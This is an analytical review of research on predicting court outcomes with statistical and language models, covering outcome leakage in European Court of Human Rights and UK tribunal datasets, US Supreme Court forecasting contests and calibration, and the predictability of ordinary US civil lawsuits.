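Santosh, Xu and colleagues explain in *Deconfounding Legal Judgment Prediction for European Court of Human Rights Cases* (2022) that Court staff draft the facts section while a case is under way but do not finalise it until the judges have decided. According to an expert on the Court in their team, the decision can shape the drafting. The Court may highlight the national authorities' failures when it finds that the state failed in its duty to protect someone, or their efforts when it finds that the state did enough. Deleting words such as "violation" does not remove this kind of leakage.

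The team also found much cruder cues in the benchmark of Chalkidis and colleagues. About 2,600 of the training cases were inadmissible complaints labelled "no violation", although the Court had not examined whether there was a violation. They made up nearly three-quarters of the training cases with that label. Almost all of their facts sections open with a formula giving the applicant's name, nationality and lawyer. In other judgments this information appears in the procedure section, which the dataset leaves out. That section comes before the facts and the Court numbers its paragraphs continuously, so the facts of an inadmissible case also begin at a lower paragraph number than those of other judgments. A model could recognise many non-violations from the paragraph numbers alone.

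Santosh and colleagues showed that models used this shortcut. A model trained on the original text had a macro F1 of 0.81, which fell to 0.51 when they removed the paragraph numbers from the test cases. They could also flip the models' predictions by inserting the word "represented", which occurs in the standard phrase about the applicant's lawyer, into the facts of a case that had ended in a violation.

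But when they removed the numbers before training as well, the model scored 0.83. They then used simple decision trees to find the most predictive words, and the expert marked those with no legal relevance. Next, they trained the main model alongside a set of opposing models, each trained to recover an unwanted cue, such as the country, the length of the text or a marked word, from the main model's internal representation of the case. The main model was trained to predict the outcome while preventing the opposing models from recovering these cues. Its macro F1 was still 0.82.

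The team's other results make it doubtful that the facts contain enough legitimate evidence for a score of 0.82. They asked the expert to mark the relevant paragraphs in 50 test cases and compared these with the paragraphs that had most influenced each model. About 30% of the original model's paragraphs matched the expert's, compared with 28% for paragraphs picked at random. The fully treated model reached only 34%, and the researchers suspect that it had come to rely on irrelevant cues they had not found. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026) reports a similar mismatch on a newer dataset from the Court, although the methods for identifying influential passages are unreliable.

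A better test is to remove the inadmissible cases. Santosh and colleagues did this with another dataset, telling the model which articles the applicant had invoked. When they counted only rejected claims as non-violations, F1 was about 0.6. The drop from 0.82 suggests that much of the original benchmark was easy for reasons unrelated to the merits of the complaints, but it does not measure the effect of the shortcuts, because the score and the task are both different.

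### Forecasts from real pre-judgment documents

In the survey by Medvedeva and McBride, only 12 papers (7%) used data suitable for forecasting, and seven of those used text. The 12 papers covered nine courts and reported scores between 56 and 79%. Only one of the seven text-based papers exceeded 70% accuracy, reporting 75% using communicated cases from Strasbourg.

*JURI SAYS*, by Medvedeva, Xu and colleagues, describes a public website that also uses communicated cases as input. The site forecasts the outcomes of pending cases and later shows the Court's decision beside each forecast. Forecasting pending cases rules out leakage, but COHUBICOL, a research project on law and computation, warns that the site's forecasts rest on only part of the information the judges will consider.

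The same weakness complicates Medvedeva and colleagues' comparison of classification and forecasting. The best model's F1 fell from 0.92 on the facts in judgments to 0.64 on communicated cases, which lack the government's answer. Watson and colleagues point out that a score can fall in such a comparison both because the leakage is gone and because legally relevant facts are missing. The drop of 0.28 combines the two effects, and the experiment does not show how large each one is.

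### Removing leaked phrases from tribunal judgments

The UK Employment Tribunal does not make the parties' original claim and response forms available to researchers on any scale, so Watson and colleagues tried to measure leakage inside published judgments. They took 33,158 claims from 13,253 judgments. For each claim, they gave their models a description of a few words, such as "discrimination due to age", and a summary of the facts averaging about 80 words. A language model wrote the summaries under instructions to leave out the outcome. A language model also labelled the outcomes of the 32,030 training claims, while a human expert read the full judgments to label the 1,128 test claims. Other annotators checked the test inputs for leakage, and at least one of them found it in 289 of the test claims (26%).

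The best models had a macro F1 of about 0.62, higher than a large language model given a few examples (0.54) and law PhD students who read the same short texts. All but one of the trained models did better on claims that leaked the outcome than on clean ones. The exception used only single words and could not recognise phrases such as "was unfairly dismissed".

One of the best models based its predictions on 5,000 three-word phrases. The researchers asked a language model to pick out those that plausibly revealed the outcome, and it chose 200, or 4%. They then tested the phrase-based model under four conditions:

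| Condition | Macro F1 |
|---|---|
| Trained and tested on all phrases | 0.623 |
| Trained on all phrases, tested without the 200 | 0.609 |
| Trained and tested without the 200 | 0.616 |
| Trained on the 200 alone | 0.561 |

Watson and colleagues conclude that models use leaked phrases when these are available, but can still draw on other useful evidence without them. The first claim is well supported. The 200 phrases alone produced a score not far below the full model's, and the full model gave some of those phrases its largest weights.

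The second half is less certain because it depends on how well the list of 200 captured the leakage. A law professor and a PhD student checked a sample of 30 phrases and agreed with each other on 73%. The language model's answers matched the student's on 67% and the professor's on only 53%, little better than a coin toss. The list probably contains phrases that don't leak the outcome. One of the strongest signs of a win was "unauthorised deduction from", but an unpaid worker would describe the claim in almost the same words before any hearing. If such phrases are on the list, part of the 0.561 came from information that a real forecaster would have.

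The list also can't include leakage that has no characteristic phrase. A tribunal that believed the employer may leave out some of the worker's allegations, and the summary will then omit them too. Retraining without the 200 phrases doesn't fix this, so 0.616 is a score for classification with less leakage and may still overstate how well the model would forecast. The differences between the first three conditions are also small for a test set of 1,128 claims. The study is more useful for its method, which other researchers can apply to any set of judgments, than for its estimate of how much leakage matters.

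### Predicting the size of damage awards

If the Strasbourg court finds a violation, it can order the state to pay for suffering, humiliation and other harm that has no market price. It sets the amount on what it calls an equitable basis, without a published formula. In *How Much is a Human Right Worth?*, Pu, Gonzalez-Salzberg and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could predict the award, using 14,575 judgments in which the Court had found a violation. They trained the models on cases up to July 2019 and tested them on 2,897 decided between December 2021 and March 2026. The models received the facts, or a list of features extracted from them, together with the articles violated and details such as the country and its economy. The researchers withheld the amounts applicants had asked for, the government's comments on those amounts and the Court's explanation of the award.

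Guessing the median award in the training data every time gave an average error of €11,006. The best model, a set of decision trees that used the extracted features, had an average error of €9,881, only 10% lower. Language models given only the case and instructions did worse than the median guess in all but one configuration. They sometimes multiplied an award by the number of applicants. In one case with 195 applicants, a model predicted €1.5 million when the Court had awarded €7,500.

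A few very large awards dominate these averages. The 4% of test cases with awards above €50,000 account for about half of the best model's total error. The model's median error was €2,315. On a set of cases that a legal expert had identified as especially difficult, which included every Grand Chamber judgment, its average error was more than twice that on the full test set.

Pu and colleagues also gave the withheld material, including the applicant's demand and the Court's explanation of its award, to two AI agents that could look up legal rules and earlier cases. The agents' average error fell by about half, from €18,220 to €8,810 for one and from €16,571 to €8,819 for the other, and they became almost perfect at recognising cases in which the Court had awarded nothing. The Court's explanation is leakage, but the demand is not, because it exists before the ruling and often acts as a ceiling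 on the award. The researchers added both at once, so the improvement does not show how well a forecaster could do with the demand alone.

Some of the remaining error also reflects judicial discretion rather than bad predictions. Pu and colleagues note that several amounts may be legally defensible on the same facts, but their measure counts every departure from the actual award as a mistake. They do not estimate the range of defensible amounts, so the benchmark cannot show how much of the error comes from discretion.

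### Cases the model has already read

A language model can also reproduce an outcome that is not in its input if the judgment, or a newspaper article about it, was in its training data. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) report that models in their early experiments had memorised cases from the Court, especially famous ones. Splitting the cases by date does not prevent this leakage if the model was trained after the last of them.

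They therefore tested GPT-5.4, released by OpenAI in 2026, on free-speech cases published from April 2025 onwards. The model's training data ran to the end of August 2025, so it could still have included about half of these cases. Using only later judgments would have left even fewer cases, and an older model would have been weaker.

Even with this possible advantage, GPT-5.4 barely beat the baseline of always answering "violation", which was right in 77% of the 22 cases. The model was right in 77 to 82%, depending on the instructions, so its best result was one case better. With so few cases, the test cannot rule out an ability to predict the rulings, but it gives no evidence of one. Three law students also rated how thoroughly the model argued each case, and their ratings barely correlated with whether its prediction was right.

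One case shows that an input can leak information about the outcome and still omit information the model needs. A Turkish prisoner had complained about restrictions on printed material sent to him. The model read the facts as the Court had written them after hearing both sides, and it suggested that the restrictions had no proper basis in national law. The Court held that they did, partly because neither side disputed it. The lack of dispute was clear from the parties' submissions, which the model had not received.

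### Scores above and below the ceiling

In the earlier example of 100 complaints, knowing whether the government kept occupancy records raised the accuracy ceiling from 84.5% to 90.5%. A model that reads in the judgment that the government "produced no occupancy records" could therefore score 90%, more than any forecaster could expect when the complaint arrived. If the text also contains a phrase that gives away the ruling, the model could be right every time, even in cases where all seven judges could have gone either way. Its score would then exceed the ceiling set by everything anyone could have known before the ruling.

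Incomplete documents lower prediction scores. The best accuracy possible from the applicant's side alone is lower than what a lawyer with the whole file could achieve, and a weak model may not reach even that. The F1 of 0.64 on communicated cases is therefore best read as a minimum, which a better model or a fuller file might raise. The 0.92 on judgments is not a maximum, because it comes from text written after the outcome was known. Neither figure shows how predictable the Court's rulings are to someone with all the evidence.

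## Forecasts of US Supreme Court decisions

The US Supreme Court is a better place than the European Court of Human Rights to test real forecasting. The briefs, the lower court's decision and the transcript of oral argument all become public before the ruling, so a forecaster can read most of what the justices read without relying on anything written afterwards. The same nine justices hear almost every case, and the Court reports how each of them voted. But it now decides fewer than sixty argued cases a term, so a forecaster's score in one term is an unreliable guide to the next.

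### Six facts against 83 experts

The best-known contest between a statistical model and legal experts took place in the term that began in October 2002. As Stiglitz recounts, Theodore Ruger and three colleagues gave a simple model six facts about each case: the court it came from, the area of law, the type of petitioner (the side asking the Court to overturn the decision), the type of respondent, whether the lower court's decision leaned left or right, and whether the petitioner made a constitutional claim. They compared its forecasts with those of 71 law professors and 12 appellate lawyers, who forecast only cases in their own fields, before oral argument. The model got 75% of the cases right and the individual experts 59%. The majority view of the experts on each case was right 66% of the time.

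On individual votes the two sides were level, at 67 to 68%. Accuracy on votes and accuracy on case outcomes can differ because a forecaster can miss four votes in a unanimous case and still name the winner, while one wrong vote can be enough to get the outcome of a 5–4 case wrong. Feldman (2026), in *How Statistically Predictable Were 2025/2026 Term Supreme Court Argued Case Outcomes?*, makes the same point about models whose few errors fall on the pivotal justices. Feldman also notes that petitioners have historically won at least 66% of the time, so a forecaster who always picked the petitioner would probably have predicted outcomes better than the average expert.

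Ruger's model worked only while the same nine justices sat together. In *A General Approach for Predicting the Behavior of the Supreme Court*, Katz, Bommarito and Blackman (2016) set out to build one that could cover the Court's whole history. They used a random forest, which averages the forecasts of many decision trees, each trained on a different random sample of the data. To predict each term from 1816 to 2015, they trained the model only on earlier terms. It correctly predicted the outcomes of 70.2% of about 28,000 cases and 71.9% of the justices' votes.

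Over the past century, the model was just under five percentage points more accurate than a baseline that Katz and colleagues tuned with hindsight. Across the full two centuries, it was ten points more accurate than always guessing affirmance, the most common result at 60% of cases. Always guessing affirmance is a weaker baseline because the modern Court mostly reverses.

One of the method's inputs was the time since oral argument, which is informative because the Court's quickest decisions are nearly always unanimous. A forecaster can know this only by waiting. In Stiglitz's rerun on the 2024 term, including it raised the method's score from 73%, the same as always answering "reverse", to 75%. A slightly simplified version of Ruger's six-fact model scored 72%, so neither of the older methods would have beaten always answering "reverse" that term for someone forecasting on the day of argument.

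### Forty-six cases out of 56

Stiglitz's own model is a version of Llama 3.1, a 70-billion-parameter language model that Meta released in July 2024, trained further on the justices' earlier votes. Other language models first condensed each case's briefs, lower court decision and argument transcript into a structured summary, which recorded the legal stakes, how often each justice questioned each side, and who interrupted whom. The summaries contained no press commentary. The model used them to estimate the probability that each justice would vote to reverse. A program then simulated the Court's vote 10,000 times for each case, allowing for the justices' tendency to vote together, and counted how many simulations ended in reversal.

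The strongest rival was FantasySCOTUS, a free online league that combines human players' forecasts of the justices' votes. According to *Congratulations To Kirill Muzyka, Chief Justice of FantasySCOTUS for OT 2024* (2025), a post on The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog written mostly by law professors, the crowd got 76% of 55 cases right in the 2024 term and 83% the term before. Players can revise their forecasts until the Court releases its decision, whereas the forecasts from Stiglitz's model were final when oral argument ended.

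| Forecaster, 2024 term | Votes | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Stiglitz's model | 74% | 82% |
| The same model without oral argument | 70% | 71% |
| FantasySCOTUS crowd | 81% | 76% |
| Katz and colleagues' method, as of argument | 68% | 73% |
| Ruger's six-fact model | 68% | 72% |
| Always "reverse" | 65% | 73% |

The 82% is 46 cases out of 56. The standard error of such a proportion is

√(0.82 × 0.18 / 56) ≈ 0.051

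or about five percentage points, which gives a 95% range of roughly 70 to 90%. Every other figure in the last column lies inside it.

Because all the forecasters faced nearly the same cases, it is fairer to compare them on the cases where their predictions differed. Stiglitz's model could only beat the constant guess by predicting an affirmance. It predicted nine and was right about seven, which accounts for its entire lead. Coin tosses would get at least seven of nine right about 9% of the time. The lead may well be real, but one term is not enough to establish it. The 501 individual votes are better evidence that the model had learned something, though the nine votes in a case are far from independent.

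The model's lead over the crowd is even smaller. Stiglitz breaks the results down by the size of the majority, and the percentages for the 54 cases in that breakdown imply that the model predicted 44 correctly and the crowd 42. The crowd's score changed by seven points from one term to the next. The crowd was clearly better at predicting justices' votes, but it had more time and more information.

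Llama 3.1 came out before the 2024 term began, so it can't have memorised the rulings. But if any of the language models that wrote the summaries was trained on text about those rulings, its summaries could be slanted towards the actual outcome without stating it.

### What the justices reveal at argument

Stiglitz also trained a version of the model without the oral argument transcripts. It got 40 cases right, six fewer than the full version and one fewer than always answering "reverse". It predicted seven affirmances, of which three were correct. The full model's entire advantage over always answering "reverse" therefore came from the transcripts.

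A drop is to be expected if the accuracy ceiling depends on the forecaster's information. Its size is less certain, partly because there are only six cases. Stiglitz also points out that oral argument will look more valuable when it is added to a poor model, and a better model might have extracted some of the same signals from the briefs. Chief Justice Roberts once counted questions in 28 cases and found that the side asked more questions lost 86% of the time, but his count doesn't show how many of those losses a forecaster could have predicted before argument.

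Oral argument can help a forecaster in two ways. It may reveal how a justice had already decided to vote, which is information that existed before the argument but that the forecaster lacked. Or it may help to form the vote, in which case nobody could have known the vote earlier. Kirill Muzyka, who won the league that term, describes both in the same post. Muzyka attended the argument in *Mahmoud v. Taylor*, about religious parents who wanted to withdraw their children from lessons with LGBT themes, and thought the justices had already made up their minds. Muzyka found technical disputes about the wording of a statute the hardest to predict, and thinks the justices often arrive at those arguments without firm views and explore the question.

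Muzyka listens mainly for friendly questions that help an advocate, and finds Sotomayor, Jackson and Alito easy to read and Roberts, Thomas and Barrett reserved. The model's results partly match these impressions. Adding argument data raised its accuracy by ten points or more for Sotomayor, Jackson and Gorsuch and hardly at all for Thomas and Barrett, but it also did not help with Alito, whom Muzyka finds easy to read. Gorsuch was the extreme case, since without the transcripts the model correctly predicted only about 55% of his votes.

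Muzyka scored 4,840 of a possible 4,950 points. At ten points a vote, that would mean 98% of votes correct. This is so far above every other record that it needs an explanation before anyone treats it as a measure of how accurate forecasts can be. Josh Blackman, who founded the league, estimates in *Justice Alito* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) that its best players predict up to 85% of cases correctly.

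Prediction market traders also respond to oral argument. On the morning of 5 November 2025, prices on Polymarket and Kalshi implied about a 40% chance that President Trump's tariffs would survive in the Supreme Court. After the justices had questioned both sides, the implied chance fell to about 25%. The Court ruled against the tariffs the following February. That result is nearly as consistent with a 40% forecast as with a 25% one, so only a long series of such markets could show whether their prices are calibrated.

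### Divided courts can be easy to predict

One might expect close votes to be the hard ones to forecast. Stiglitz's breakdown of the 2024 term, which leaves out here a single 6–2 case that both forecasters got right, doesn't bear this out:

| Final vote | Cases | Model correct | Crowd correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9–0 | 23 | 87% | 87% |
| 8–1 | 3 | 100% | 67% |
| 7–2 | 10 | 60% | 50% |
| 6–3 | 9 | 89% | 89% |
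| 5–4 | 8 | 75% | 75% |

The 6–3 cases were as predictable as the unanimous ones. In many of them, including *Mahmoud*, the six conservative justices outvoted the three liberals. A forecaster needs to know little beyond the justices' ideologies to predict such cases. The model also correctly predicted 90% of the cases decided in June, when the Court tends to issue its most controversial rulings, compared with 67% of those decided from March to May. Rulings can therefore be easy to predict even when the justices disagree about what the law requires.

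When the model found no strong signal, it defaulted to predicting reversal and did badly. According to Stiglitz, it missed five of the six unanimous affirmances and both 5–4 affirmances. (These figures don't quite match the table, where 87% accuracy on 23 unanimous cases allows only three misses, so the breakdown is best treated as approximate.) Stiglitz suggests that in some lopsided cases the justices agree on a procedural point that was not prominent in the lower court. A forecaster may then judge the main dispute correctly and still get the ruling wrong.

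Knowing a justice's ideology can also mislead. In *Thompson v. United States*, the defendant had been convicted of making false statements to a federal banking agency. The model predicted that Alito and Thomas would vote against him, probably because they usually side with prosecutors. Both voted for him because the statute punishes "false" statements and does not mention merely misleading ones. The model was least accurate for Alito, predicting 67% of his votes correctly, and most accurate for the liberal justices Sotomayor and Jackson, at 86%. With only about 55 votes for each justice, some of these differences will be due to chance.

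### Why criminal cases looked unpredictable

Among subject areas, the model did worst on criminal procedure, where it predicted six of ten cases correctly, compared with 11 of 12 on judicial power and all eight on civil rights. Without criminal procedure, its overall accuracy would have been 87%. The gap could be due to chance. If the model's ten misses had fallen at random among the 56 cases, any given group of ten cases would have included four or more misses about 7% of the time, and the worst of several groups would have reached that number more often.

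If the difference is real, Stiglitz thinks it could come from open texture, with the law leaving more questions unsettled in criminal procedure than elsewhere, but names two other explanations that the data can't exclude. First, the model may be weak in that area. Language models write poor code for Stata, an older statistics program, because they have seen few examples of it, and this doesn't show that Stata is indeterminate. Stiglitz considers such a weakness unlikely in a large model trained on virtually every area of law. Second, the cases may differ because different people bring them. A defendant facing years in prison has reason to pursue a weak claim that a company would settle or drop, so criminal cases may involve smaller ambiguities even if the law is as clear as in any other field.

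Stiglitz proposes checking the first of these explanations with more data, by testing whether the model is calibrated within each area. Good calibration would be weaker evidence than the article implies, because a forecaster can be perfectly calibrated and still overlook a useful fact. Comparing the model's accuracy with and without oral argument transcripts is more informative. Without them, the model predicted votes in criminal procedure and First Amendment cases much less accurately than votes in other areas. Adding the transcripts brought its accuracy in both areas roughly into line with the rest, so much of what had looked unpredictable could be learned from about an hour of questioning.

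### A ceiling read from the model's own doubts

If a model's probabilities are right, they imply an accuracy ceiling. Stiglitz reports that the model's case probabilities fit a normal curve with a mean of 0.65 and a standard deviation of 0.15, which is enough to calculate the ceiling, though the article doesn't do so.

The expected accuracy is 0.5 plus the average distance of the forecast probability from 0.5. The centre of the curve lies μ = 0.15 above 0.5, and its spread is σ = 0.15. The standard formula for the average distance is

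σ√(2/π) × e^(−μ²/2σ²) + μ × (1 − 2Φ(−μ/σ)) ≈ 0.073 + 0.102 = 0.175

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal curve that lies below x. A calibrated model with these probabilities should therefore be right about 67% of the time, or in about 38 of the 56 cases. Stiglitz's model was right in 46. Luck could produce so large an excess, but if the cases were independent it would do so only a little more than 1% of the time.

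More likely, the model was underconfident. Its average forecast was a 65% chance of reversal, but the Court reversed in 73% of the cases. Every forecast it made with at least 75% confidence was correct. Its Brier score for cases was 0.16, better than the score of about 0.205 expected from calibrated probabilities with the same spread. The supposed ceiling of 67% is also below the 73% accuracy of always predicting reversal.

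The average calibration error of about six points that Stiglitz reports is for individual votes. For cases, sorted into only three groups, the error was nine points. Good vote probabilities don't guarantee good case probabilities because, as with the seven Strasbourg judges, the result also depends on how often the justices vote together. If each of the nine justices is 65% likely to vote to reverse, the Court will reverse 83% of the time if they vote independently and 65% of the time if they always vote together. A simulation that assumed too much agreement would therefore pull its forecasts towards 50%. That this happened here is only a guess, but whatever the cause, the model's case probabilities made the Court look less predictable than the model's accuracy showed it to be.

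### Language models and remembered cases

Because fine-tuning a model on the Court's history takes work, many lawyers will ask a general-purpose chatbot instead. Amit Haim and colleagues (2026) tested several such models on the 2023 term. By Stiglitz's account, the models correctly predicted between 76 and 82% of the cases, slightly fewer than the human crowd that term. The Court had issued all of those rulings by the summer of 2024, so a model trained on more recent data may have memorised them.

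Researchers sometimes try to prevent a model from using memorised outcomes by telling it to ignore them. In one experiment in *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026), a model receives the facts of a case and the key legal question, and predicts a justice's answer. The prompt tells it not to use information from the actual opinion or outcome. But this instruction can't remove what the model has memorised, and the model's one-letter answer doesn't show whether it reasoned or remembered. It is also not known how many outcomes models have memorised. In *Large-language memorization during the classification of United States Supreme Court Cases*, Ortega, Joshi and Borkowski (2025) had models sort the Court's decisions by topic, which doesn't show how well they recall who won.

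The study by Stillwell and Harrington has a cleaner design because it used the 2025 term. The four models, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4, all came out before the first argument of that term, so they can't have learned the rulings in training. They relied on the Court's usual alignment and predicted too many ideological splits, especially in politically prominent cases that the Court decided on narrow, technical grounds. Newer models have since replaced all four and may do better.

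In *Forget Left vs. Right. Here's What Really Drives the Supreme Court*, SCOTUSblog editor Sarah Isgur reports the same pattern for the term before. A popular AI model, given the briefs in each case, predicted that 21% of the decisions would be unanimous and 42% would be 6–3. In fact, 42% were unanimous and 15% were 6–3. Isgur blames the press coverage that models learn from, which describes the Court in partisan terms far more often than it did in 1980.

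Isgur concludes that language models are "notoriously bad" at predicting the Court's decisions, but these figures concern the size of the majority rather than which side won. A model that predicts a 6–3 reversal when the Court reverses 9–0 gets the winner and six of the nine votes right. But it gets the nature of the case wrong, because it predicts a political split over a question on which all nine justices agreed. A model can therefore score well and still be of little help to a lawyer deciding which arguments to make.

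### Forecasts made before the ruling

Some forecasters now publish their predictions in advance. Stiglitz has posted forecasts for the 2025 term online. *The Economist* has a tool called SCOTUSbot, and Good Judgment Open's *2025-26 Supreme Court "SCOTUSbot" Forecasting Challenge* invited the public to compete with it. In April 2026 Justice Sotomayor said that AI's ability to foresee rulings "shows we're way too predictable", according to a Washington Examiner headline. SCOTUSbot, however, began with high-profile cases. If these resemble the June cases in Stiglitz's test, they are among the easiest of the term to predict, and success with them is weak evidence of accuracy in the technical disputes where forecasters do worst.

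Published forecasts might also influence the rulings. According to Stiglitz, Chief Justice Roberts has worried that a judge would need "a great deal of courage" to go against a confident algorithm. If judges started to defer to such forecasts, they would become more accurate without the law becoming any clearer.

*Chatrie v. United States* concerned geofence warrants, which let police obtain data on the phones that were in a given area at a given time. The lower court had ruled against Chatrie, who wanted the evidence from his phone excluded. After the argument, the Associated Press reported that the justices seemed inclined to allow such warrants, as Feldman recounts. In June 2026, while the case was pending, the National Law Review published forecasts from three commercial legal AI systems that its contributors had given the case materials. All three predicted that Chatrie would win, two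 by 5–4 and one by 7–2. The Court then held by 6–3 that obtaining his location records was a search under the Fourth Amendment. The systems correctly predicted the winner where experienced reporters had misread the argument, but none predicted the vote correctly. The three forecasts count as little more than one because the systems had read the same materials, and a reversal was already the more likely result before they read them.

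## Forecasts of ordinary US civil lawsuits

Most ordinary US civil lawsuits, such as those over unpaid bills, car accidents and lost jobs, end without a trial. Lera and colleagues tried to forecast how such lawsuits end, using 102,721 civil cases filed between 1996 and 2022 in the state and federal courts of 12 states. Their model makes a new forecast at each of the 835,190 filings and court orders in these cases, based on the record up to that point.

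### From court files to probabilities

A language model first answers a fixed list of questions about each document, such as how much money the plaintiff wants and whether the judge has ruled on a motion to dismiss. It also writes a summary of up to 500 characters. Another program converts the summary and the full text into embeddings, lists of 384 numbers that are similar for documents with similar content. The researchers use the embeddings to find the 10, 50 and 1,000 finished cases that most resemble the current one, and record how often plaintiffs won them. These results and the track records of the judge and the law firms give 98 features per document. Boosted decision trees then turn the features into probabilities of a plaintiff win, a plaintiff loss and a settlement. This method adds up many small trees, each correcting the errors of those before it.

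The model is 61% accurate overall, against a baseline of 45%, but its reliability varies widely between forecasts. When it gives a plaintiff win a probability above 90%, it is right 97% of the time, and when it gives a plaintiff loss a probability that high, it is right 95% of the time. Only about one document in twenty gets such a confident forecast. The model underpredicts plaintiff wins. When it does forecast a win, it is correct 77% of the time, but it misses 60% of the documents in lawsuits where the plaintiff went on to win. It overpredicts settlement, and 43% of its settlement forecasts are wrong.

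The five most useful features all record how plaintiffs fared in similar earlier cases. Lawyers assess new claims in much the same way. The records of judges and law firms added little, perhaps because the outcomes of similar cases already reflect their influence.

### Entropy as a measure of difficulty

To measure how hard a case is, Lera and colleagues take the entropy of the forecast over the three outcomes:

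H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + p₃ ln p₃)

If the model gives a lawsuit a 70% chance of settlement, a 20% chance of a plaintiff loss and a 10% chance of a plaintiff win, the entropy of the forecast, using natural logarithms, is 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80. The maximum is ln 3, or about 1.10, when all three outcomes are equally likely. Average entropy in the test data is a little over 0.8, so this example is about as uncertain as a typical forecast.

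Entropy doesn't depend on which outcomes are in doubt. A lawsuit with equal chances of a win and a loss has an entropy of 0.69, and so does one with equal chances of a loss and a settlement. In the first, the forecaster can't tell who would win. In the second, the claim may be plainly weak, with doubt only about whether the defendant will pay to settle it. Learning about the law from these forecasts requires separating the two cases, and Lera and colleagues suggest repeating the analysis with a measure that leaves settlement out.

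### Why more information seemed not to help

Three of the study's findings suggest that some lawsuits stay hard to predict no matter how much is known about them. The first comes from comparing the full model with a simpler one that used only basic features, such as the area of law, the types of party and the state of pending motions. The researchers sorted the test documents into fifteen equal groups by the entropy of the full model's forecast. In the group where the full model was most certain, the two models disagreed about 3% of documents, and the full model was right in 90% of those disagreements. In the group where it was least certain, they disagreed about 45%, and the simpler model was right slightly more often.

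This result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the cases were classed as hard using the full model's forecasts. Suppose that in each of 100 lawsuits, the basic features make a win and a loss equally likely. Adding the text of the filings makes the outcome of 40 of them 90% certain and doesn't change the forecasts for the other 60. Sorting by the full model's entropy puts the 40 among the easy cases, where the text appears to help a great deal, and the 60 among the hard ones, where it appears useless. But all 100 were hard to predict without the text, which largely resolved the uncertainty in 40 of them. If the full model is right that three outcomes are equally likely, every guess has a one-in-three chance of being correct, so a lack of improvement in the hardest group follows almost from the definition. Sorting by the simpler model's entropy would be a fairer test.

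The second finding is that the model's uncertainty barely changes as a lawsuit proceeds. Among cases of the same final length, entropy stays between 0.82 and 0.84 throughout. Across all cases, average entropy rises from about 0.77 for the earliest documents to 0.88 for the latest, because easy cases end early and the late documents come only from long cases, which were hard to predict from the start. Useful new information should on average make a well-calibrated forecaster more certain, so either the later filings contain little that bears on the outcome or the model fails to extract it.

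The second possibility deserves more weight than the article gives it. The embedding for each forecast blends all the documents filed so far, so one decisive affidavit may barely change it. The researchers also left out exhibits, reasoning that they rarely contain information about the merits. But parties attach contracts, photographs and medical records as exhibits, and a lawyer would want to see them before giving an opinion.

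A regression on a few observable traits explains 35% of the variation in entropy, the uncertainty of the model's forecasts. Compared with bankruptcy cases, tort cases (claims for injuries and other civil wrongs) are 0.69 standard deviations more predictable, while property, intellectual property and business disputes are 0.27 to 0.37 standard deviations less predictable. Cases in state courts are easier to predict than those in federal courts, and cases between individuals are easier than those between companies. Lera and colleagues conclude that the remaining uncertainty is "far from random". That is true of which cases are uncertain, but the outcomes of those cases may still be random, just as someone can know which coins on a table are fair without being able to predict how they will land. The 35% also describes only how much a simple formula captures. Because the model computes every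 forecast from its 98 features, some combination of them would explain all the variation in entropy.

### Unsettled law or an incomplete record?

Lera and colleagues acknowledge that their data can't show whether these patterns come from unsettled law or from facts missing from the court record. A defendant's insurance coverage is one such fact. Analysis Group, a consulting firm, used AI to read the complaints in more than 700 securities lawsuits and still could not explain much of the variation in how they settled. One reason it gives is that the defendants' insurance policies, an important influence on settlements, are not public.

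The differences between areas of law also fit poorly with the idea that entropy measures indeterminacy. Tort cases were the most predictable in the data, even though many depend on whether the defendant took reasonable care, a very open-textured standard. Insurers may settle these cases so routinely that the forecaster seldom needs to know what a court would consider reasonable.

No one has shown that a better model would fail on the hard cases. The trees' information about the text comes mainly from the win rates of similar cases and from embeddings compressed from 384 numbers to eight. The researchers tried trees with up to three successive splits, and the deepest setting performed best, so deeper trees might have done better still. A random forest, which they tried as a check, scored 62.7%, slightly more than the main model, but all of these models used the same features and so miss the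 same information. A current language model could be tested on lawsuits too recent for it to have memorised. It could read the complete filings and connect a date in one document with an admission in another.

Some of the error comes from the labels. Many parties settle privately and then tell the court only that they are dropping the case. The study counts such a dismissal as a plaintiff loss, although the plaintiff may have received a large payment. This is one reason only 34% of its cases count as settlements, while an earlier study of two federal districts put the rate at about two-thirds. A model that correctly predicted a private settlement would be scored as wrong, and some of the confident loss forecasts scored as correct may involve plaintiffs who were paid. These labeling problems add to the three parts of the error described earlier, because even someone who knew everything about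 the merits of a dispute could not tell how the clerk would record its end.

### Which disputes reach a judge

Even perfect forecasts of these lawsuits would describe only the disputes that people bring to court. The standard account of how disputes get there is the selection hypothesis, from Priest and Klein's *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (1984). Stiglitz has tested it on Supreme Court cases, and Klerman and Lee explain its reasoning step by step in *The Selection of Disputes at Forty* (2025).

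Accident claims can be modeled as points on a line that measures how careless the defendant was. The legal standard is also a point on this line, and the plaintiff wins if the claim falls beyond it and loses otherwise. Both parties know the standard, but each can only estimate where their own case lies, and their errors are independent.

Errors of the same size change the estimated chance of winning much more when a case is near the standard. If the plaintiff places the case exactly on the standard and the defendant places it one standard deviation lower, they put the plaintiff's chance of winning at 50% and 16%. If the plaintiff places it three standard deviations above the standard and the defendant places it two above, the gap between them is the same, but their estimates are 99.9% and 97.7%, so they almost agree about the result.

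Now suppose that $100,000 is at stake, that a trial would cost each side $15,000, and that settling would cost each side $5,000:

| | Close case | Clear case |
|---|---|---|
| Plaintiff's estimate of winning | 50% | 99.9% |
| Defendant's estimate of the plaintiff winning | 16% | 97.7% |
| Least the plaintiff will accept | $50,000 − $15,000 + $5,000 = $40,000 | $99,900 − $15,000 + $5,000 = $89,900 |
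| Most the defendant will pay | $16,000 + $15,000 − $5,000 = $26,000 | $97,700 + $15,000 − $5,000 = $107,700 |
| Result | Trial | Settlement |

In general, the parties go to trial if

(plaintiff's estimate − defendant's estimate) × amount at stake > trial costs − settlement costs

where the costs are the totals for both sides. Here the right-hand side is $20,000, so the estimates must differ by more than 20 percentage points. Such gaps occur mostly near the legal standard. Disputes that reach judgment should therefore be closer than disputes in general, and much closer than all the situations that the law governs, most of which never cause a dispute. If courts find half of the cases before them hard, it doesn't follow that half of all legal questions are hard.

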